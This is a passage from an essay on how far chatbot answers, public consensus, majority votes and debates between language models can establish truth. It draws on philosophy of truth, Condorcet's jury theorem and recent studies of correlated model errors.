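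Users can also keep a record of how often a chatbot is right, as long as the record covers a narrow subject. Suppose a translator has checked a chatbot's answers to 30 questions about Spanish grammar and found them all correct. If one answer in ten were wrong, 30 correct answers in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, since 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. The translator therefore has good evidence that the error rate is below 10%, but only for similar questions, not ones about Spanish law, and only if the company hasn't changed the model.

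Magnus asks why anyone who will consult a traditional source anyway should bother with a chatbot. One good reason is that finding the right page often takes much longer than reading it. The objection is stronger against people who want a quick answer and will not open the link, and Magnus expects many users to do this.

### Learning from sentences that mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from chatbot output by reading a meaning into it, as with the answer about bats, even though they think the output itself has no meaning. They deny that this is testimony, because they think nobody has told the user anything, and they leave open how it can produce knowledge.

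One answer is that people can learn truths from a chatbot as they do from an instrument. If an ant's trail happens to spell out a true sentence, a reader who believes it is right only by luck, because ants' trails don't tend to spell out truths. Chatbot output, read as English, is true far more often than chance would explain, at least on familiar subjects. A user who has evidence of this can infer the fact from the sentence, much as a sailor infers a coming storm from a falling barometer.

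Hattiangadi and Schoubye also ask whether users lose their justification if they wrongly think the chatbot is asserting something. Fricker's example of the passengers suggests they can keep it if they have another good reason to rely on the chatbot. A user who believes an answer only because "it wouldn't lie to me" has no such reason.

The advice to choose the reading most likely to add to one's knowledge carries a further risk. It does no harm in the case of bats, but a generous reader could always find something true in a vague answer about a person's health, and would come to think the chatbot more accurate than it is.

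### How much a citation adds

Suppose that a user gives a chatbot's answer a credence of 60%. The answer cites a web page, and the user opens it to see whether it supports what the chatbot said. With invented figures, say that this check succeeds for 95% of true answers and 20% of false ones. False answers sometimes pass because the page itself is wrong. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence in light of evidence, then gives

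P(true | citation checks out) = (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.57 / 0.65 ≈ 0.88.

If 60 of 100 such answers are true, and the citation checks out for 57 of them and for 8 of the 40 false ones, then 57 of the 65 answers that pass are true, or about 88%. Only 3 of the 35 answers that fail are true, so a failed citation should lower the user's credence to about 9%.

If the user checks carelessly, confirming only that the page exists, perhaps 70% of false answers would pass. That leaves 28 false answers alongside the 57 true ones, so the credence rises only to 67%.

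A confident tone is no evidence that an answer is true if it is equally common in true and false answers. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are true. If 90% of each kind sound confident, then 54 true answers and 36 false ones do, and the credence stays at 60%. ChatGPT's assurance to the lawyer that the cases were real was likewise no evidence if it would have said so either way. Tone can be some evidence, though, because models do hedge somewhat more when they are wrong. If 85% of true answers and 75% of false ones contained no hedge, an unhedged answer would deserve a credence of 63%.

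### Verdicts that come with a certificate

Users often skip such checks, and *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes that the system do more of the checking. In areas where errors can do serious harm, such as elections, welfare and medical triage, a system could state that a claim is true or false only if it supplied a certificate that others could inspect and contest. Otherwise it would have to answer "Undetermined" and give a reason, such as a lack of evidence. The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement has no truth value until someone has proved or refuted it. Jülich does not extend this view to truth in general, so "Undetermined" means only that the system is not entitled to give a verdict.

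Jülich's example is a fictional energy minister whom journalists accuse of leasing out oil reserves in return for bribes. A chatbot calculates a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the public record supports the accusation, along with a range certain to contain the score. An outside authority has set a threshold of 0.7. The verdict is "Asserted" if the whole range is at or above the threshold and "Denied" if the whole range is below it.

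| Public record | Range of the score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports and leaked documents | 0.42 to 0.81 | Undetermined |
| A congressional report that the minister took payments | 0.76 to 0.84 | Asserted |
| Alternatively, a report and court proceedings that clear the minister | 0.12 to 0.29 | Denied |

An ordinary system might turn the early press reports into a score of 0.73 and reply that the minister was probably corrupt. Under Jülich's rule, the citizen would instead learn that the question is open and what kind of evidence could settle it.

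The rule for denials needs to change. If the range were 0.50 to 0.60, the verdict would be "Denied", although the record gave the accusation considerable support. The verdict would mean only that the support fell short of 0.7, but most citizens would take it to mean that the minister was innocent. A second, lower threshold for denials would solve this problem.

A certificate does part of what a responsible speaker does by giving the grounds for a claim. Jülich wants it to come with rules about who can demand a new check and how a successful challenge changes the verdict. Outside auditors would have full or shared control of the checking, so that nobody had to take the company's word for it.

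The proposal works best in mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof. People who doubted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude in November 2026 could run the Lean code themselves. No such check exists for corruption. A certified range can show that the system calculated its score correctly, but not that the score accurately measures what the minister did. Jülich accepts that a certificate does not guarantee truth, and that a valid one can be based on biased data. In the minister's case, the most useful part of the certificate would be the link to the congressional report, which a citizen can read and dispute.

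For large models, current methods can often guarantee only very wide ranges, so the system would frequently answer "Undetermined". Jülich worries that frustrated users would go back to chatbots without such limits, and that groups poorly represented in the data would get fewer verdicts and face more delays. A company could also avoid awkward questions by defining the system's scope narrowly or giving it too little computing time to reach a verdict. Jülich therefore wants auditors to be able to examine these settings and any changes to them.

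These burdens may be justified when an office uses a system to decide who receives a benefit. For everyday questions, a chatbot should link to a source that supports its answer or make clear that it has none. This weaker rule would bring much of the gain with far less effort. The value of either check depends on how often false claims would pass it. If one false claim in five could obtain a certificate, the certificate would be no better at exposing errors than the citation in the example above.

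## What public debate and consensus contribute to truth

If a chatbot answers that the energy minister's guilt is undetermined, people still have to settle the matter. Journalists publish documents, the minister's lawyers dispute them, and a court may convict. Suppose that after years of argument, nearly everyone agrees that the minister took bribes. That outcome could contribute to the truth in three different ways:

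- The agreement might make it true that the minister took bribes.
- The agreement might be evidence that the minister took bribes.
- The debate might settle what the community treats as true, so that a judge can pass sentence and voters can choose somebody else.

Public agreement cannot make an accusation that a minister took money true, because the minister either took it or did not before anyone wrote about it. Agreement does make some other things true.

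### Facts that depend on agreement

A twenty-euro note is a piece of printed cotton that is money only because people in the euro area accept such notes as money. Philosophers call facts that exist because people collectively accept them institutional facts. John Searle described their general form as "X counts as Y in context C". Here X is a genuine note, Y is twenty euros and C is the euro area.

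People can be wrong even about institutional facts, such as whether a banknote is money. People accept a general rule about which notes are money, and a particular note may fail to meet it. A perfect forgery is still a forgery even if a thousand people handle it without suspicion.

Agreement does not determine the age of the Earth. In 1897 the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated, from the rate at which the planet loses heat, that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old, and would be even if every scientist had agreed with Kelvin.

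Court verdicts are a mixed case. When a jury convicts, the defendant acquires a legal status that lets the state imprison them, and that status is an institutional fact. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, whether the verdict is correct depends on what the defendant did. Verdicts don't make people guilty, which is why someone can be wrongly convicted.

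| Question | What agreement contributes | Could everyone be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| How old is the Earth? | evidence | yes |
| Did the defendant do it? | some evidence, and a decision about how to treat the defendant | yes |
| Is this note worth twenty euros? | the rule that makes such notes money | yes, if the note is a forgery |
| Is Pluto a planet? | the definition of "planet" | yes, about whether Pluto fits the definition |

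Some philosophers think that what truth consists in depends on the subject. *A Framework for Validating IS Research* (Mingers and Standing, 2017) describes a comparison with winning, which takes checkmate in chess and a majority of sets in tennis. Truth about money might then consist in agreement, and truth about the Earth in matching the world. But a correspondence theorist can also explain the money case: agreement creates a fact about a banknote's value, and the sentence "This note is worth twenty euros" is true because it matches that fact.

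Pluto is the hardest of the four cases to classify. On 24 August 2006, members of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) voted in Prague on the meaning of "planet". Under their definition, a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto shares its region with thousands of other icy bodies, so it fails the last condition. The IAU (2006) announced, without a count, that the definition had passed by a large majority. The resolution that made Pluto a "dwarf planet" passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions.

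The vote changed the proposition that astronomers express with the words "Pluto is a planet". It changed nothing about Pluto itself, which was still orbiting the Sun, as the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006) reminded teachers that October. A teacher who said those words in 1990 was using an older sense of "planet" and made no mistake. The new sense could easily have been different. According to Schilling's *Planets and Dwarf Planets*, a draft published eight days before the vote would have kept Pluto as a planet and added several other bodies, including Ceres.

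Once astronomers have chosen a definition, they cannot vote on which objects fit it. Scientific American's *Pluto and the folly of planethood* reports a calculation from April 2026 that the Sun destroys small debris in Mercury's orbit in about four million years, whereas Mercury would need about seven million to clear it. Strictly, then, Mercury may not have cleared its neighbourhood. The IAU had secured Mercury's status as a planet by naming the eight planets in a footnote, which the magazine's columnist thinks defeats the purpose of a definition. The columnist also thinks that "planet" has fuzzy borders and that astronomers should not try to define it.

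The astronomer Jean-Luc Margot disagrees. He and two colleagues have proposed a measure of how strongly a body dominates its orbit, and it sharply separates Mercury and Jupiter from Pluto and Eris. If nature has such a gap, astronomers can draw the line in a better or worse place, even though drawing it is up to them.

A discovery from July 2026 shows the difference between choosing a name for an object and establishing facts about it. *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (Mann, 2026) describes a world almost as large as Jupiter that circles a brown dwarf, an object too heavy to be a planet and too light to be a star. One of its discoverers polled about 100 astronomers on what to call it, and about 60% chose "exosatellite", 20% "planet" and 5% "moon". By contrast, the team learned its orbital period, 171 days, by watching the brown dwarf wobble.

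Agreement on what a word means also has to come from the people who use it. Science Friday's *Should Pluto be a planet again?* (2026) reports that NASA head Jared Isaacman wants President Trump to restore Pluto's status by executive order. An order might change the wording on NASA's website, but it would change how astronomers use the word "planet" only if they went along with it.

### Truth as what inquirers would agree on

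Consensus theories of truth hold that a claim is true if inquirers would agree on it under suitable conditions. Hardly anyone thinks that current majority belief is enough to make a claim true. Two cases are difficult for consensus theories. In one, everybody agrees with Kelvin about the age of the Earth and nobody ever finds the mistake. In the other, a baker in Madrid sold 212 loaves on a certain day in 1603, but nobody wrote the number down and no trace of it survives.

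The best-known consensus theory comes from C. S. Peirce, who defines the truth in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example is the speed of light. One scientist works it out from the movements of Venus and the stars, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others from experiments on Earth. Their results differ at first but move closer together as each improves the method. This convergence does not come from the scientists persuading one another. Peirce had written in an earlier manuscript that the final conclusion depends entirely on the observations.

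Peirce has a good answer to the problem of unanimous error. He accepts that human perversity might lead everyone to believe an arbitrary proposition for as long as humanity lasts. The proposition would still be false, because enough investigation would overturn it, even if another species had to do the investigating.

He also anticipated the problem of lost facts, and replied that nobody can be sure a question is beyond solution. His example was that only a few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. But starlight still reaches us, while the baker's sales have left nothing to examine. The baker certainly sold some number of loaves, but another million years of inquiry would not produce agreement on what that number was.

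A defender of Peirce could say that inquirers standing in the shop would have agreed on 212. They would have, but because the baker sold 212 loaves, so their agreement cannot be what makes the number right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether Peirce meant to define truth by consensus. Peirce also calls convergence a "cheerful hope" of scientists, and the baker's case does not refute that hope.

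Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, put more weight on discussion. According to the lecture slide *Habermas' consensus theory of truth*, his early theory held that a sentence is true if and only if people can uphold it in rational discourse. Everyone who might take part must have an equal chance to do so and to offer interpretations and justifications. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he had found a similar ideal in the salons of earlier centuries, where people were supposed to discuss matters of common concern as equals, free of social and economic pressure. The ideal explains why some agreement is worthless. For example, everyone in the minister's own department may declare the minister innocent because they are afraid for their jobs.

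But fair debates can also end in error. If the whole of humanity had discussed the age of the Earth in 1700, as equals and with complete honesty, they might reasonably have settled on a few thousand years, since nobody knew about radioactivity. Habermas could have required the participants to have all the relevant evidence, but no real debate would meet that condition, and in the baker's case there is no evidence to give them.

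By the late 1990s, Habermas had stopped defining truth as what people would accept in an ideal debate. A new argument can undermine the justification for a claim, but it cannot make a true claim about the past false. Even in an ideal debate, the participants may be fallible, so Habermas concluded that justification and truth are different. He still regarded debate as the way to find out what is true. He also still explained the rightness of moral norms by what people would accept in an ideal debate, because he thought there were no independent moral facts for norms to match.

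The American philosopher Richard Rorty also saw that gap between justification and truth, but thought it made no practical difference. He argued that people cannot step outside their beliefs to compare them with the world, and can only give reasons to one another. Someone who wants the truth will therefore act exactly like someone who wants to justify a belief to more and better-informed people. In 1979 Rorty suggested that truth is roughly what our peers let us get away with saying. This would fail as a definition, because Kelvin's peers could have accepted his figure of 40 million years for the age of the Earth even though it was wrong.

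Rorty's more careful position was that philosophers do not need a theory of truth. He pointed out that people use the word "true" both to endorse a claim and to add a caution, as in "justified, but perhaps not true". The caution reminds them that somebody may later raise an objection they cannot answer, so it allows for the unanimous error. For the baker, Rorty can use the deflationist's schema, on which it is true that the baker sold 212 loaves if and only if the baker sold 212 loaves. He can account for both cases only because he no longer defines truth as agreement.

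Rorty's claim that the difference between truth and justification never affects what people do is harder to accept. Suppose a historian finds a box of unread letters that might refute something all her colleagues believe. If she wants only their agreement, which she already has, she has a reason to leave the box shut, but she will open it if she wants to know what happened. Rorty could answer that she should seek the agreement of a better audience, one that has read the letters. But it is hard to explain why that audience is better without saying that the letters are evidence about what happened.

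### How much a majority proves

Agreement that does not make a claim true can still be good evidence for it. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how good in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote, and it makes three assumptions:

1. One of the answers is correct, whatever the group decides.
2. Each voter has the same chance *p* of choosing the correct answer, and *p* is more than one half.
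3. The voters are independent, which means that learning whether some of them are right tells us nothing about whether the others are.

Suppose that three voters are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

So the group is right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than one voter alone. With 101 voters, the same method adds up the chances that exactly 51 are right, exactly 52, and so on up to 101. The table also includes the case where each voter is right only 40% of the time, which breaks the second assumption.

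| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

The votes behave like tosses of a biased coin. The share of heads can vary widely over a few tosses, but over many it settles near the probability of heads on each toss. If that probability is 60%, the share will almost certainly end up above one half, and if it is 40%, almost certainly below. Majority voting in a large group therefore amplifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong.

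Jurors who vote in secret without speaking to each other can still violate the independence assumption, because they may all have believed the same lying witness. When errors are correlated in this way, the figure of 98% no longer holds. Dietrich (2008) argues that the assumptions about independence and competence are never justified together. Jurors may well be right more often than not across trials of every kind, but shared evidence then links their votes. Considering only trials with one particular lying witness may make the votes independent, but each juror is then more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the conclusion that huge groups are practically infallible, and defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better than smaller ones.

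Condorcet's theorem cannot support a consensus theory of truth, because it assumes a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. A jury deciding whether a minister took bribes can be right or wrong in this sense. The theorem applies much less well to the 237 astronomers who voted to call Pluto a dwarf planet, unless one definition of a planet was already correct before they voted.

The number of scientists who accept that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old is also a poor measure of the evidence, because most of them have never dated it themselves. The better evidence is that several radioactive elements, which decay at very different rates, give about the same age. Peirce was impressed by the same kind of convergence in measurements of the speed of light.

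### What debate adds to a vote

A vote only adds up the judgements people already have, whereas a debate can change them. If discussion raised each voter's chance of being right from 40% to 60%, a majority vote among 101 people would go from almost always wrong to almost always right. Depending on how people conduct it, discussion can also lower that chance, for example when a persuasive speaker misleads everyone.

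The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people must allow dissent to reach the truth. Silencing a true opinion deprives them of the chance to correct a mistake, and silencing a false one deprives them of the clearer understanding that comes from defending the truth. Mill thought people are capable of sound judgement mainly because they can correct their errors through discussion and experience. Experience alone is not enough, since people have to argue about what most facts mean.

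Mill sees a great difference between relying on an opinion because nobody has managed to refute it and using it to justify stopping people from trying. He is answering the objection that governments, which raise taxes and fight wars without being infallible, should also be free to ban opinions they sincerely think are false and dangerous. He replies that our best-supported beliefs have no protection except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". He gives the example of Newton's physics, which people could trust because anyone was free to question it. A ban on questioning Newton would have prevented Albert Einstein from completing the theory of gravity that corrected Newton's in 1915.

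For Mill, agreement counts as evidence only if people who disagree could have made their case. Even then, the agreed view can be wrong. He believes the Athenian court that condemned Socrates for impiety and corrupting the young honestly thought him guilty.

Mill also did not think that truth always defeats persecution. Its real advantage, he wrote, is that when people suppress a true opinion, others will usually rediscover it. That is a reasonable hope for a law of physics, but not for the number of loaves that the baker sold. In *Truth and Politics* (1967), the political theorist Hannah Arendt distinguishes rational truths, such as those of mathematics and science, from factual truths about what people did. If somebody burned every geometry book, people could probably work out the theorems again. But Soviet history books left out Leon Trotsky's part in the Russian Revolution, and if every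 other record and witness had disappeared too, nobody could have recovered that fact by reasoning.

For Arendt, facts are "beyond agreement and consent". She tells a story about Georges Clemenceau, who led France at the end of the First World War. Someone asked him whom future historians would blame for the war. He replied that he did not know, but that they would certainly not say that Belgium had invaded Germany. Historians may arrange the facts from their own perspective, and more than one account of the war's causes may be defensible, but they have no right to alter the facts.

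Arendt does not think that debate should always end in one answer. Whether to pardon the convicted minister, for example, is a matter of opinion. To form a good opinion, in her view, people have to imagine how the question looks from the positions of others who are not present. They need not adopt those people's views, and they should not simply join the majority. The more standpoints they consider, the better their judgement will be. Arendt treats even human equality as a matter of opinion. In her reading, when Thomas Jefferson wrote "We hold these truths to be self-evident", he conceded with the words "we hold" that equality in politics depends on people's agreeing to it. She thinks facts should inform such opinions, and she calls freedom of opinion a farce if people cannot get factual information.

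Arendt goes too far when she claims that exchanging opinions contributes nothing to establishing facts. A majority of witnesses may be lying, as she points out, and a vote among them would not expose the lie. But a lawyer who questions them one at a time may well expose it. In her own essay, she singles out courts and universities as institutions that states protect from political pressure and that make truth their highest standard, and both find facts partly by arguing about evidence.

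### Conditions for useful criticism

The philosopher of science Helen Longino explains why even careful observers need critics. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), argues that data never single out one theory, because people need background assumptions to connect the two. The church records from Murcia, for instance, support the claim that prayer brings rain if one assumes that prayers work, and support a claim about droughts if one does not. Scientists may not notice an assumption that all their colleagues share. Somebody with a different point of view is more likely to see it, so Longino thinks that a consensus can count as knowledge only in a community that meets four conditions:

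1. It has public forums where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. Its members do more than tolerate criticism, and their beliefs change over time in response to it.
3. It has public standards to which critics can appeal, and people can criticise those standards too.
4. Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that consensus does not come from political or economic power or from shutting out dissenters.

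The last condition does not give an untrained person the same say as an expert on every question. Longino calls this condition "tempered equality" in a later book, as Rolin (2021) notes.

Longino's list resembles Habermas's but avoids the main problem with his early theory because it does not define truth. A community could have met all four conditions in 1700 and still been wrong about the age of the Earth. The conditions work better as a guide to when a consensus is good evidence.

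Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that Longino's version of objectivity comes down to agreement on local standards. These standards vary. Scientists often prefer simpler theories, usually those with fewer kinds of things in them. Longino describes feminist critics of science who prefer theories that give different kinds of things equal standing instead of reducing them to one. She doubts that either preference leads to truth in every context. If she is right, two communities could meet all her conditions, look at the same data and accept different theories.

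Both groups also require a theory to fit the observations, which partly answers Freedman, and Longino considers observations the hardest grounds to overturn. Once measurements of radioactive decay contradicted Kelvin's figure, no local standard could justify keeping it. But when two theories fit the observations equally well, agreement within one community is weak evidence that its theory is the true one.

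The IAU's decision about Pluto only partly met Longino's conditions. The debate was public, and members rejected the original draft within eight days, so criticism seems to have had some effect. But only a few hundred of about 9,000 members were there to vote, according to Scientific American, and very few of them were planetary scientists. Margot and his colleagues proposed their more exact definition for the 2024 assembly, but Mann reports that officials chose not to take it up. Margot's group has not decided whether to try again at the next assembly, in Rome in 2027.

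## How a model's answer differs from the outcome of a public debate

A chatbot asked whether Pluto is a planet will normally answer that it is a dwarf planet. Astronomers reached that answer by arguing and then voting in Prague, while the chatbot learned it from training text, much of which reports what the astronomers decided. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares such models with print, markets and representative democracy, and on many questions a model's answer resembles the result of a debate that people held before its training.

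How closely a model's answer resembles the outcome of a public debate depends on what people happened to write down. Someone who posts an opinion a thousand times influences a model more than someone who posts it once, unless the developers remove the copies. Someone who only spoke at a meeting has no influence unless somebody wrote about what they said.

### Five points of comparison

Suppose a court convicts the energy minister of taking bribes, and a chatbot gives the same answer when a user asks about the case.

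| | The court | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who may object? | The minister's lawyers, before the judgment | Any user, but only within one conversation |
| Is there a record of the reasons? | The judges publish them | The model can write some, but others may have produced the answer |
| Who can reopen the matter? | A higher court, if the minister appeals | The company that runs the chatbot |
| Who answers for mistakes? | The judges and the state | The company, to a limited extent |
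| Is the procedure public? | Mostly | Mostly not |

A user may persuade the chatbot by showing it a bank statement that clears the minister, but the next user will get the old answer. The chatbot may also accept a bad objection, because nobody in the conversation argues the other side. A company could fix much of this by publishing objections, letting other people reply, and using the result in every later conversation.

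When judges publish their reasons, an appeal court can find where the reasoning went wrong. A model's weights contain no list of the texts that led to an answer, and an explanation the model writes afterwards may be plausible but made up. Links to sources make an answer easier to check, and Jülich's inspectable certificates would help more.

A chatbot with a search tool can find new evidence without anyone's permission. But the company that runs it can also change its answer when there is no new evidence, by retraining the model or rewriting its instructions, and does not have to tell anyone. The company could instead keep a public log of such changes and let outsiders demand a review.

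The legal duty that Wachter and colleagues propose would make companies answer for their chatbots' errors. In public debates, often nobody has to correct a mistake, even when a whole country comes to believe it. A court is an unusually orderly kind of debate. Only a few hundred astronomers voted on Pluto's status, and a well-designed chatbot could be more open to objections than that meeting was.

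Better design could remove or reduce all five differences, but it could not give a chatbot's answer the authority of a verdict. The court's judgment changes the minister's legal status because the community accepts the court's decisions, while the chatbot's answer does not change it. People could agree to be bound by a chatbot, but its authority would then come from their agreement, not from its design.

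Some debates also have no outcome yet. If citizens have not decided whether to pardon the minister, the written record contains no decision for a model to learn. The model could predict their decision, but hearing one another's arguments may lead them to a different one.

### How many votes a crowd of models is worth

A user who distrusts one answer could ask many models and take a vote. Condorcet's theorem makes large majorities look almost infallible, but only if the voters err independently. When their errors are correlated, statisticians can calculate how many independent voters would be as informative as the group.

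Suppose that each of *n* votes has the same variance *v*, and that the average correlation between two voters' errors is *r*. The average of the votes then has the variance

(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The average of *m* independent votes has the variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voters:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

A thousand voters with *r* = 0.3 count as 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3. Adding more voters hardly helps, because *m* cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is also about 3.3.

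Extra votes from copies of the same model add very little information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven small and medium-sized models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between a model's repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Stronger models also repeat their mistakes. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), the few mistakes that leading models made on an American law school admission test recurred in all five attempts, so voting across attempts could not correct them.

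Reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more similar but less frequent. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. With the smaller model, two wrong answers to the same hard science question matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without it. But across all the tests and both models, reasoning cut the share of problems on which a model was right less than half the time from 37% to 14%. A vote among a model's answers is most likely to go wrong on these problems.

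Different models are more independent than copies, though much less so than their brand names suggest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 votes.

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had the same individual accuracy but made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases.

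Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on such tasks. The comparison with models favours people, because the correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 human annotators. If most of those annotators made the same mistake, it would count as the right answer, and models that avoided it would appear to share an error.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models classifying software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were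 more similar among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models from different companies. A second strong model therefore can't be relied on to catch most of the first one's mistakes.

### Errors that no majority can correct

Combining different models still helps somewhat. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Groups of three different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average.

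Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why the gain is often small. If two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, the share they both accept is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their verdicts on those claims from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%. In experiments that read models' verdicts with truth probes, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by the same amount, and the share fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, the share was slightly higher for mixed pairs than for pairs from one family.

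An average correlation can also hide questions that defeat every model. Suppose that 5% of questions contain a trap that fools all models, and that on the rest each model errs independently 10% of the time. Two models are both wrong on

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1² = 5.95%

of the questions. With 67 models, the share that all of them get wrong is still 5%, and no method of choosing among their answers can go below it. Chen found something similar when 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, tried 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard estimate from their average correlation would have predicted about 2.1%.

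A user can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. But if both accept only the false statement, the user can't distinguish them from two models that are right.

Voting works better when wrong answers are spread across different options, because the correct answer can then win with less than half the votes, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model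 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, so the vote often discarded a right answer that only a minority had given. In a debate, that minority can explain why it is right.

### What happens when models debate

In a typical debate between models, each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and reasons, and then answers again. Researchers hope that a model with a sound argument will persuade the rest.

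In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether the arguments make a difference. They had teams of up to 30 copies of a model answer independently, then revise their answers twice. In the debates, each copy saw the others' answers before revising. In one comparison, each copy saw only its own earlier answer, presented as a teammate's. In another, it saw answers to unrelated questions.

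On hard mathematical word problems, debate corrected more answers than it spoiled. But copies that only reviewed their own answers did almost as well, with a gap of at most three percentage points, and the unrelated answers led to similar gains. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from a second attempt at the question, and little from the arguments.

Debate also made the copies agree more. On the word problems, 30 debating copies ended up only as diverse as about 1.8 independent answers, compared with about 6 for copies that did not see one another's work. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies were no more diverse than one. Of the changes that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing models with different architectures raised this limit on diversity. The result is a reason not to count agreement after such a debate as 30 independent answers. However,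 agreement is not a problem when all the copies have moved to the right answer, and most of the models tested were much smaller than today's leading systems.

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, describe two more problems that earlier research found. In an ordinary debate between models, beliefs tend to form a martingale, which means the expected belief after a round equals the belief before it. If the models start with an average confidence of 60% in the right answer, argument will raise it in some debates and lower it in others, but on average it will remain 60%. Models also tend to become more confident from round to round, with or without good reason.

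Giovannelli and Kent think that debate is more useful on questions without an answer key, where a better argument can always overturn a position. In their system, each model keeps a structured record of its thesis, definitions, assumptions, evidence, claims, and any relevant objections and uncertainties. Every claim has a strength between 0 and 1 and cannot be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on. If an opponent undermines an assumption, the claims built on it may weaken. The strength of the thesis is the average strength of its *n* claims multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1), so a thesis with one claim of strength 0.9 scores 0.45, and one with three claims of strength 0.8 scores 0.6.

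This system records reasons much better than an ordinary chatbot, since a reader can see which objection changed which belief. But a model could raise its score under the formula by splitting one argument into three. The system also needs another model to judge the exchanges, and the user chooses the principles of logic and ethics that the judge applies. In Giovannelli and Kent's experiments, this choice determined the overall course of the debate. Two users could record every step and still get different outcomes because they chose different principles for the judge.

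### Whether an opaque system should decide what is true

In 2023 the businessman Elon Musk announced plans for "TruthGPT", an AI system that would seek the truth. Bailey and Schneider (2023), in *AI Shouldn't Decide What's True*, replied with an argument about knowledge:

1. To know that something is true, people need a justification for believing it.
2. A solid justification requires a transparent process for arriving at the belief.
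3. Chatbots are opaque, because nobody can read a rationale from billions of numbers.
4. So people should not leave it to chatbots to decide what is true.

They add that biased training text will lead to biased answers, and that a government or company could build a chatbot to push its own ideology. They argue that readers have less chance to reach their own conclusion from a chatbot's few paragraphs than from a list of search results, which at least lets them compare websites.

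Nobody can read a judge's reasoning from the judge's brain, just as nobody can read a model's reasoning from its internals. Courts are transparent because judges have to give reasons that other people can test. An opaque system can meet the same standard if it produces something that people can check without trusting the system. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude and the Lean community certified. Many chatbots now also link to their sources, which partly answers the complaint about search results.

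Bailey and Schneider's argument is stronger where no such check exists. If a chatbot weighs five conflicting witnesses and concludes that the minister is guilty, a reader can look up what each witness said but cannot test how the chatbot weighed them. A judge's reasons may also be incomplete or insincere, but lawyers can question them, a higher court can reject them, and the judge has to apply the same reasons in later cases.

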